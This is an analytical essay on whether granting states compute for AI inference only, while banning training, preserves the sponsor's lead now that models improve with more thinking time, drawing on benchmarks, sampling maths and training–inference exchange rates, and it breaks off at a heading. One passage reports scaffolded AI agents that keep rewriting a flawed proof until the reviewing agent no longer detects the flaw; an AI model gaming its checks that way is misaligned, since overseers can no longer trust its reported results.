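# Does sharing AI compute for inference only preserve a capability gap when models improve with more thinking time?

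## What does inference-only compute sharing give, and what does it withhold?

In inference-only compute sharing, one state (the sponsor) gives another (the recipient) computing power, or "compute", for running artificial intelligence (AI) models, on condition that the recipient does not use it to train models. The idea comes up in discussions of international AI agreements, where states with little AI industry would want something in return for accepting limits on what they develop. The recipient could use AI in its hospitals, ministries and firms, while the sponsor would keep its lead because only it could still make better models.

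Sharing compute for inference only may no longer preserve the sponsor's lead. Since late 2024, the leading developers have released "reasoning" models, which give better answers when they use more compute on each question. Compute for running models therefore improves the quality of the work as well as increasing the amount. How much of a lead the sponsor keeps depends on how much this improves the work of a state that can never retrain the model.

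### Training, inference and FLOP

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides a model's life into three stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs like the good ones more likely. In deployment, people use the model. A ban on training covers the first two stages because both change the weights.

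During inference, a deployed model takes in text and produces new text in word fragments called tokens, without changing its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run inference.

Training and inference use the same sort of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP (each is roughly one addition or multiplication). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Generating a single answer takes far less compute than training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token of training text, while inference takes about two operations per weight for every token the model reads or writes. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens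 takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and writing a 1,000-token answer with it takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The compute used for the training run could therefore generate about thirty billion such answers.

The developer pays for training once, though, while somebody pays for inference every time the model is used. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, makes the same distinction and treats inference as a recurring cost that grows with use. More "thinking time" just means more tokens, or more attempts, from the same weights. If the model above writes 100,000 tokens of working before its 1,000-token answer, that answer costs about a hundred times as much.

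### The bargain

Proposals of this kind draw heavily on nuclear diplomacy. Belfield sketches an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified regulation of the most advanced ("frontier") AI could import the best chips. The incentive to join is access to chips for frontier training runs and large-scale inference. An inference-only grant offers less because it excludes the training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also treats the distribution of AI resources as a way to bring in states that are not at the forefront. The recipient can give up all training or only training runs above a certain size, as in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

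Compute is only one of the things a sponsor could share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sort the options into three groups:

- the resources that go into AI development, namely compute, technical talent, data and information about training methods;
- access to finished AI systems, through applications, through interfaces to models on the developer's own servers, or through openly released models;
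- money, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue.

One argument for sharing compute is that it is flexible. A recipient could use it to train a new model, fine-tune an existing one (train it a little further for a particular purpose) or run applications. If the compute is in a sponsor's cloud, the sponsor can also adjust the amount or withdraw it.

An inference-only grant allows only the last of those three uses. Read strictly, it would stop a recipient from fine-tuning a model on its own language or case law, since fine-tuning changes weights. The recipient could still write detailed instructions for the model, connect it to national databases and build software around it. This makes the grant a hybrid of GovAI's first two groups. As with ordinary access, somebody else made the model. But the recipient controls how the chips are used, within the ban, and most of the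 sponsor's difficulty comes from the recipient's freedom to use a thousand times more compute on one problem than on another.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing compute, and an inference-only grant serves some of them much better than others. The first is economic growth and development in poorer countries, which compute for running models plausibly helps a lot. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary with the same title, note that users in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, which suggests that many states are short of chips rather than model weights. The second motive is technological self-determination, a state's capacity to develop and regulate technology on its own terms. An inference-only grant serves this motive poorly. Dennis and colleagues warn that conditions such as a restriction on developing competing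 models could undermine this capacity, and an inference-only grant imposes such a condition.

The third motive is geopolitical. A leading state can make benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement, which Dennis and colleagues call a "Grand Bargain" and compare to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Sharing can also make losing the AI race less harmful, so that a state behind the frontier has less reason to take risks to catch up. But Dennis and colleagues also cite modelling by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing some technologies could narrow the gap enough to tempt a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. If this is right, a sponsor has to care about the size of the gap even when its only aim is to prevent a race.

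### Telling the two uses apart

Large-scale training generates far more network traffic than inference. In training, many copies of a model process different text and must exchange gradients (the corrections to the weights) at every step to stay identical. Copies that answer users' questions don't need this exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured the difference on two linked machines with two chips each. Traffic between the machines averaged about 1 GB/s in training and about 10 kB/s in inference, a factor of 100,000, so a cap on the connection's speed could block big training runs while allowing inference. They call their work a starting point and leave open whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning, which is largely inference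 with a small amount of weight-changing computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more broadly that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as the two kinds of work converge. Unless noted, what follows assumes that recipients comply with the ban on training.

### Three measures of a gap

A "lead in AI" can mean at least three things. The peak gap is the difference between the hardest tasks the sponsor can do and the hardest tasks the recipient can do. The volume gap is the difference in how many tasks of a given difficulty each can do in a given time. The lag is the time between the sponsor reaching a level of capability and the recipient reaching it.

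These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a sponsor, Arland, signs an agreement with a recipient, Belmark. At the signing, Arland's best system can do tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. Belmark's can do 10-hour tasks, a level it has only just reached and Arland reached twelve months earlier. Over the next year, Belmark uses its new chips to run the same model for longer on hard problems, with better software around it, and gets to 30-hour tasks, which Arland first managed three months before the signing. Meanwhile, Arland trains a model that can't do harder tasks than its old one but is much cheaper to run, and builds more data centres.

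| | At signing | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest task: Arland / Belmark | 40 hours / 10 hours | 40 hours / 30 hours |
| **Peak gap** | 30 hours | 10 hours |
| Ten-hour tasks done per day: Arland / Belmark | 10,000 / 1,000 | 100,000 / 4,000 |
| **Volume gap** | 9,000 tasks a day | 96,000 tasks a day |
| **Lag** | 12 months | 15 months |

The peak gap has fallen by two thirds, while the volume gap has grown more than tenfold. The lag has also grown. Arland's peak did not change all year, but Belmark took until the end of the year to reach a level that Arland had passed fifteen months earlier. If Arland had instead trained a model that could do 200-hour tasks, the peak gap would have jumped to 170 hours, regardless of the count of ten-hour tasks.

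Belmark also faces a trade-off between how much inference it uses on each task and how many tasks it can run. Ord points out that if developers use 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many tasks. Belmark may well be able to do 30-hour tasks but have enough compute for very few of them.

The measure to watch depends on what the sponsor is worried about. Economic weight roughly follows volume. Peak performance matters far more for someone who wants a weapon design, because a few successes are enough. Ord makes this point about thieves who steal a model's weights and need high performance on only a few tasks. The lag matters to anyone who needs time to prepare, for instance to repair software before other states have systems that can break into it.

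### Where does new capability come from?

On one view, a grant of inference-only compute already gives the recipient much of the capability that matters. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability is moving from training to deployment by three routes: more inference per task, "scaffolds" (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts), and compression, which fits capable models onto cheap hardware. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and GovAI, makes a similar case about "non-model gains", which are improvements that do not depend on a better base model. It stresses that these gains cost little compared with pre-training, and that the recipe for a good scaffold spreads freely once known, whereas a company can keep its weights to itself. Ord likewise expects extra inference to substitute for some missing training. *Ban the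 H20*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, criticises American export controls for overlooking inference compute as a driver of AI progress. If these arguments are right, a recipient's chips become more useful whenever someone publishes a better scaffold or a cheaper way to run a model, and the recipient need not train anything to benefit.

The opposing view is that each new level of capability still comes with a newly trained model, and that the grant withholds the compute to train one. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition between states, training unlocks new capabilities and inference delivers them. Belfield explicitly assumes that more training compute and data will keep producing better models, and he admits that his institutions would be "much less motivating" if that failed. The draft treaty's caps on training rest on the same link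 between larger runs and more capable models. *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a ChinaTalk conversation about export controls with the historian Chris Miller and the compute-policy researcher Lennart Heim, suggests that future systems may need millions of chips for pre-training, which could widen the gap again. On this view, a recipient can keep getting more out of a given model but has to wait for someone else to train the next one.

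*Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, its reasoning counterpart. For a small amount of extra compute, the score rises from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The comparison is weaker support for the first view than it appears, because o1-high had both additional reasoning training and more inference, and a recipient under the ban could supply only the inference. Epoch AI also says that reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained base model. Similar caution applies to Goemans and colleagues, because their non-model gains include fine-tuning for narrow uses, which the ban would rule out.

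Most of these sources address other policies. Ansari and Ord discuss rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute, such as the European Union's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Goemans and colleagues discuss safety regimes that focus on testing models before release, and both ChinaTalk pieces cover export controls. Belfield's proposal is the closest to inference-only sharing, but it would let compliant states train models.

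A threshold is fixed, so it fails if extra inference lifts a small model over it, whatever anyone else is doing. A capability gap closes only if the recipient gains more than the sponsor, and the sponsor can use the same scaffolds and long runs on a better model. Ord still expects the most capable models to be those that rely on large amounts of compute, and he notes that current ways of scaling inference often reach a plateau. Goemans and colleagues think that complex scaffolds can yield increasing returns when the base model is highly competent. Both concessions favour the sponsor, at least on the peak gap, but neither source quantifies the advantage.

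## How do extra compute and scaffolds improve a model that is not retrained?

A recipient that can't change a model's weights can still change how it runs the model. It can let the model work longer on one attempt, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls "sequential" scaling, or make many attempts and pick the best, which the paper calls "parallel" scaling. Many practical systems combine the two. The recipient can also check partial work and continue only from what looks sound, or build a scaffold around the model.

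Game-playing programs worked this way long before language models did. IBM's Deep Blue examined over a hundred million chess positions a second by brute force. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) reached superhuman play at Go, a more complex game, while examining orders of magnitude fewer positions, because one trained network proposed promising moves and another scored the positions they led to. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, which followed a year later, still played far worse without search.

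### One longer attempt

A language model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must solve the whole problem within that amount. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can build on them, much as a person multiplies long numbers on paper, and it can go back when a step leads to a contradiction. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt gives an ordinary model some of this benefit. Reasoning models are better at working through steps, but a recipient has to get one that is already trained.

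Long attempts also cost more per token, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, approximate the cost of one token as

2 × (weights + 2 × layers × width × tokens so far) FLOP,

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. In a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the part that grows with length overtakes the fixed part at about 53,000 tokens. From there, doubling the length of an attempt multiplies its total cost by more than two and a half, at least in the plain design to which the formula applies.

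A model can also make a mistake early in a long attempt and never correct it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) found that having models repeatedly refine their answers reduced the variety of ideas they tried and made the results worse.

### Many attempts

Independent attempts avoid this problem because each one starts afresh. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a given problem on any one attempt. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

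1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63.4% in a hundred and 99.996% in a thousand. More chips allow more attempts, which makes a rare success nearly certain but doesn't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

Brown and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They mainly measured "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, the coverage of the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more issues (29.6%) than one attempt with GPT-4o (24.0%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26.7%) in the same scaffold, for less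 than a third of the price.

Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training data contained too little code. These failures don't prove that p, the chance of success, is exactly zero, but it is close enough that the difference hardly matters to whoever is paying for the attempts.

Most cases lie in between. On the same problems, the share that the small model Gemma-2B solved rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. If it had had a 0.02% chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them. The average must therefore have come from a few problems that the model had a reasonable chance of solving, while it had almost no chance on most of the others. This makes an average score for single attempts a poor guide to how much a recipient would gain from many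 attempts.

Making many attempts with a small model is sometimes, but not always, the best use of a given amount of inference compute. Brown and colleagues found that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight version on three sets of maths problems when both used the same amount of inference compute. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better for the same compute.

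### When the verifier makes mistakes

A problem counts as solved under coverage if at least one attempt is correct, but the correct attempt still has to be identified. The usual method is to run a verifier, such as a set of software tests, on each attempt and stop at the first one that passes.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. Then a share p of all attempts is right and passes, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and passes anyway. The share of accepted answers that are right is

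p / (p + f(1 − p)).

With p = 1% and f = 1%, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about one half. The verifier accepts roughly one attempt in fifty, so running more attempts makes it more likely that the verifier will accept something. More attempts do not make the accepted answer more reliable, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula.

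The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right for other values.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

A better model or a better verifier raises the share. Two independent checks with a 1% error rate each would let through 0.01% of wrong answers and raise the top middle figure from 50% to 99%. In practice, checks tend to miss the same errors, especially if the same model runs both.

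In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that this ceiling matters for real models. They drew many solutions to short programming exercises, kept those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and graded these on a much larger hidden set. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted them to whole numbers, an error the ordinary tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

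Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, show how low the limit can be. The model had an 87% chance per attempt of solving each of the easier 58% of exercises and a 13% chance on the rest, so a single attempt was right about 56% of the time. The ordinary tests passed a quarter of its wrong solutions. By the formula above, unlimited attempts would raise its accuracy to about 72%. With these tests, the model could not match one that gets 80% right on the first try, however much inference compute it had.

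Making many attempts is even less worthwhile if wrong answers do damage. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if compute was free. When wrong answers did more harm than that, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

These experiments used 2024 models and short exercises with human-written tests. The formula still applies to newer systems, but with different values of p and f. For mathematics in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker brings f close to zero, so f no longer reduces the benefit of extra attempts.

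Where no such verifier exists, a recipient can choose an answer by vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Brown and colleagues tried both on the MATH benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the score of the best selection method barely rose, from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting plateaus because a correct answer that comes up once in a thousand attempts never wins the vote.

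Newer models are better at judging which candidate answers are right. Land gave GPT-5.2 the full reasoning behind up to 29 candidate answers at once and asked it to pick the two most likely to be right. On his public test set, this solved seven more items than a majority vote, and the judging made up 13% of the system's total cost. Land argues that the most common answer is usually wrong on puzzles that ordinary systems fail to solve, so the judge has to be able to choose a less common one. A plateau found with one generation of judges may therefore not hold for the next.

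### Checking along the way

A verifier that can check partial work saves far more compute than one that can check only the final answer. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand, so one success takes roughly 10,000 steps. If a verifier can check each step before the model moves on, the model repeats only the steps that fail. It then needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 steps in all.

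Tree search extends this idea by keeping several partial solutions, scoring them, and using compute on the most promising, as AlphaGo did with board positions. The scoring doesn't need to be perfect, but errors compound across steps. If the verifier in the ten-step example accepts a tenth of the wrong steps, 91% of the accepted steps are right, and all ten are right only 39% of the time.

Code, mathematics and hacking gain so much from extra inference because a model can find out whether each attempt worked. When a program crashes, the error message points to the line at fault. A proof checker checks every step of a proof. An attack on a computer network goes through stages such as finding a flaw, getting in and gaining higher privileges, and the attacker usually knows at each stage whether it worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute used such cyber tasks in its experiments with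 larger token budgets. Ord expects the largest gains on problems with objectively verifiable answers, and also sees potential in work that takes people a long time and calls for methodical reasoning.

A thousand drafts of a pension reform are much less useful, because nobody can run them to see which one works. The recipient has to rely on a model's opinion or on an official with time to read them. Medical advice is also hard to check when the outcome takes months to appear. The uses that attract a health or finance ministry to an inference-only grant may therefore gain less from long runs than offensive hacking does, which is a problem for a sponsor.

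Even software tests give less reliable feedback than benchmark scores suggest. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results for the same solution. In competitive programming, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be right. Such rejections only mean that more attempts are needed, but accepting wrong solutions lowers the highest accuracy that more attempts can reach. The 56% score on SWE-bench Lite also came from using the same tests to choose solutions and to grade them, so a programmer who has to write the tests first would probably do worse.

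### What scaffolds add

A scaffold can combine all these methods with tools and memory. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that divides work among many copies of a model. A coordinator splits a project into workstreams, and each workstream can call on other copies to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof. Reviewers check the results, and the system keeps a record of failed approaches to inform later attempts. It runs on standard Gemini models with no special training, so a recipient could build something like it without breaking the ban.

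A problem about geometric tilings shows how the tools help. The co-mathematician turned the problem into a standard type of logic puzzle and ran an existing solver on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, both tried to solve the problem by theory alone, which was far harder.

Epoch AI tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write the problems, describes them as ones that a professional would work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), including three that no system had solved before, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%. But the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and unlimited tokens, whereas Epoch AI's usual scaffold has a hard token limit. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge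 that their system probably cost more to run, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better organisation and how much from more compute.

They also describe how the reviewing goes wrong. Sometimes an agent can't repair a flawed argument and keeps rewriting it until the reviewer no longer finds the flaw. Each revision is then another chance for a false acceptance, like each new attempt in the simple formula. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with every round.

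Memory can matter even more than division of work. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and is scored on how many actions this takes compared with a human. The official harness, which was deliberately plain, discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move.

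OpenAI changed two settings in Sol's scaffold to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and saved compute, using a sixth of the output tokens.

ARC Prize now publishes scores for both kinds of harness. In September 2026, it tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on games it keeps private. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the "provider adapter" harness, which keeps the reasoning and summarises long conversations. With its reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 percentage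 points more than the model scored with maximum reasoning on the standard harness.

More reasoning generally helped on the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. However, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning, which was higher than at the low setting. The maximum setting was also the cheapest of the six, at about $26,000 for the whole test.

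OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so the standard harness removes something that ordinary users already have. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses is therefore not a further gain for recipients to add. A recipient with competent software would start from the higher score, but poor software could waste much of a very good model's capability.

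### Scaffolds compared with the next model

Land's work on ARC-AGI-2, an older ARC Prize benchmark, gives the clearest measure of what a scaffold costs. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule linking each pair and apply it to a new grid. Land, who works independently, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. The models produced some by reasoning in text, some by using a picture of the grids and some by writing a program. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then judged the candidates.

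On 3 February 2026, the system topped the leaderboard with 72.9%, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone at its highest reasoning setting had scored 52.9% for $1.90, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% for $2.40. The 54.0% that Land quotes for Gemini 3 Pro came from a different scaffold, built by Poetiq, according to his own table. The scaffold thus added 20 points to the score of the best model inside it, at about twenty times the price, though failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated that price. On at least one public puzzle, all 29 candidate answers were wrong, so no judge could have picked a right one.

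The lead lasted nine days, until an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think was reported on 12 February to have scored 84.6%. That gain did not come only from training, because Deep Think also uses a lot of inference compute. Its earlier preview had cost $77 per puzzle and scored 45.1%. Land had expected something like this. He writes that newer models were already narrowing the gap at a fraction of the cost, and that his design should work even better with stronger models.

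The other two benchmarks went the same way.

| Benchmark | Earlier model alone | Earlier model with scaffold | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2: 52.9% | Land's system (three models): 72.9% | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19% | AI co-mathematician: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% (corrected problems) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13.3% (public games) | Sol with memory: 38.3% (public games) | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness: 62.7% (non-public games) |

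Land's scaffold closed a little under two thirds of the gap between GPT-5.2 and the upgraded Deep Think. The co-mathematician closed somewhat more than a third of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Astra, which arrived about four months after the co-mathematician's result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds Astra's Tier 4 score to 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra overtook the improved version of Sol after about five weeks, on the harness that handicaps it. These comparisons are rough because the problems, the budgets and sometimes the companies differ within each row.

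ARC-AGI-3 also allows a fairer comparison of the gains from the new model and the adapter. On the standard harness and the non-public games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the new model accounted for 55 points. The adapter then added 37 points. The often-quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% combines both gains, as The Next Web noted when it corrected its earlier coverage.

If these cases are typical, a good scaffold gives a recipient a substantial part of the next model's improvement sooner. It is hard to tell from these benchmarks how much the sponsor would gain by putting the same scaffold around that next model, because Astra scores so close to the maximum on two of them that a scaffold could add little.

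## How much extra inference makes up for less training?

Benchmark scores give only a rough idea of how well an old model can do with extra inference, because points on different tests aren't equivalent. An exchange rate measures the tradeoff in compute, as the number of times more inference per task a model needs to match one trained with more compute.

Ord's rule for current models is that 10 times more inference on a task improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He takes it from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 study for Epoch AI by Villalobos and Atkinson, who expected that saving a factor of 10 in training would require 10 to 100 times more inference. The two statements agree because if 100 times more inference makes up for a factor of 10 in training, then 10 times more inference makes up for the square root of 10, or about 3.

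### What the 2023 study measured

Villalobos and Atkinson looked at five techniques. Two of them, pruning (deleting a model's least important weights) and training a small model on unusually large amounts of text, reduce the compute needed for inference but require more training, whereas a recipient needs to use more inference to make up for less training. They found too little data to fit a curve for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning that today's models rely on. The measurements relevant to a recipient therefore come from search in a board game and from repeated attempts at programming and maths problems.

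Villalobos and Atkinson studied programs that play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They ran programs of many sizes and let them search different numbers of positions before each move. Among weak programs, about 40 times more inference made up for 10 times less training. Among strong programs, only 13 times more inference made up for 40 times less training. Close to perfect play, more inference could no longer make up for less training, because a program needed both.

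For programming, Villalobos and Atkinson used published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many solutions to each competition problem. When only ten solutions per problem could count, 28 times more inference replaced 10 times more training, and after that extra samples stopped helping. When every solution could count, a million times more inference replaced up to 10,000 times more training. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in that figure, which comes from extending a curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of maths problems, Google's Minerva model reached a plateau even when every attempt counted.

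From this evidence and some judgement, they formed three expectations.

| Kind of task | Saving in training | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or narrow skills | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

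The rate in the bottom row is no better than in the others. Cheap checking just lets the trade continue for longer.

Ord's earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, also credits the rule to a 2021 paper by Andy Jones. That paper adds little independent support, because Jones also studied Hex, and Villalobos and Atkinson built on his data and code.

### Estimates from reasoning models

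Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much pre-training compute ordinary models would have needed to match the first reasoning models. Epoch AI based its estimates on a curve linking pre-training compute to scores within one developer's family of models. On GPQA Diamond, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times the pre-training compute. Across three science and maths benchmarks, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100.

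Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", which helps separate the effect of inference from that of reasoning training. Epoch AI assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and found that the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. If together they are worth ten times more pre-training, each is worth about three times more. Extended thinking produced 10 to 20 times more output tokens, so by this estimate that much extra inference replaced only about three times more pre-training. This is at or just below the bottom of Ord's range.

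Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, and the gains varied a lot by task. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition maths but hardly at all with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gives a newer estimate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best runs in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The models with a tenth of the training compute therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens. Ruiloba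 Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, which doesn't match these token counts.

Both figures fall within the 2023 range, but tokens are a loose measure of compute. A model with ten times the training usually has more weights and uses more compute per token. If it has three times as many weights, a smaller model that generates 14 times the tokens does less than 5 times the arithmetic. The groups also mix developers and release dates, and the training compute for most closed models is an outsider's estimate. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated sampling, so the result covers only longer runs.

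### The price of being a year or two behind

Suppose that ten times more inference replaces a factor of 10^a in training. Then m times more inference replaces a factor of m^a. A model trained with k times less compute therefore needs

m = k^(1/a)

times as much inference per task as the model it is trying to match. Ord's range of 3 to 10 puts a between 0.48 and 1. In between lies another reading of the same sources by Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, where 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training. That makes a about 0.67.

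According to figures from Epoch AI that Ord cites, pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. At that pace, the formula gives these multiples of inference:

| Age of the recipient's model | Training deficit | a = 1 | a = 0.67 | a = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 times | 5 | 11 | 29 |
| Two years | 25 times | 25 | 125 | 850 |
| Three years | 125 times | 125 | 1,400 | 25,000 |

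The range widens quickly because an error in the rate compounds each year. Ord thinks pre-training has grown more slowly since 2024. If it grows threefold a year, making up for a one-year deficit would take 3 to 10 times more inference, and a two-year deficit would take 9 to 100 times more.

A recipient that uses extra inference to make up for an older model can complete fewer tasks. Suppose Belmark's chips could do 1,000 tasks a day with the newest model. At the same quality, they could do between 34 and 200 with last year's model, and between 1 and 40 with a two-year-old model. That last range would be enough for a few research problems but not for running a health service.

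The increase over Belmark's ordinary use of its own model may be even larger, because an older, smaller model normally uses less compute per answer. In Villalobos and Atkinson's AlphaCode illustration, making up for ten times less training takes about 30 times as much inference compute as the larger model uses. They describe this as a thousandfold increase for the smaller model.

The formula also assumes that more inference can always make up for less training. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, an analysis of the economics of AI, estimates that this trade works over a range of a few orders of magnitude in many cases. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a range of no more than 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, even when techniques are combined. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in models from every half-year studied, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores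 stopped rising. Ord sees the same pattern in cost curves from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A human engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task, but each AI agent reaches a point where spending more no longer lets it complete longer tasks.

Old and new models also differ in more than training compute. If better methods made each unit of training compute worth twice as much every year, a one-year deficit would be tenfold instead of fivefold, and making it up would take 10 to 125 times more inference. The figures in the table also apply only if the newer model runs at its ordinary budget. A sponsor can let its own model think for longer too, and the larger model may gain more from doing so. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI open-weight models, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the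 other. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as many points from each tenfold increase in tokens, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench.

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to save money by keeping inference low in widely used models, which would leave outsiders plenty of room to add more. Reasoning models already use some of that extra inference, so a further tenfold increase probably brings them closer to the plateau than it would have brought GPT-4.

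### From 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

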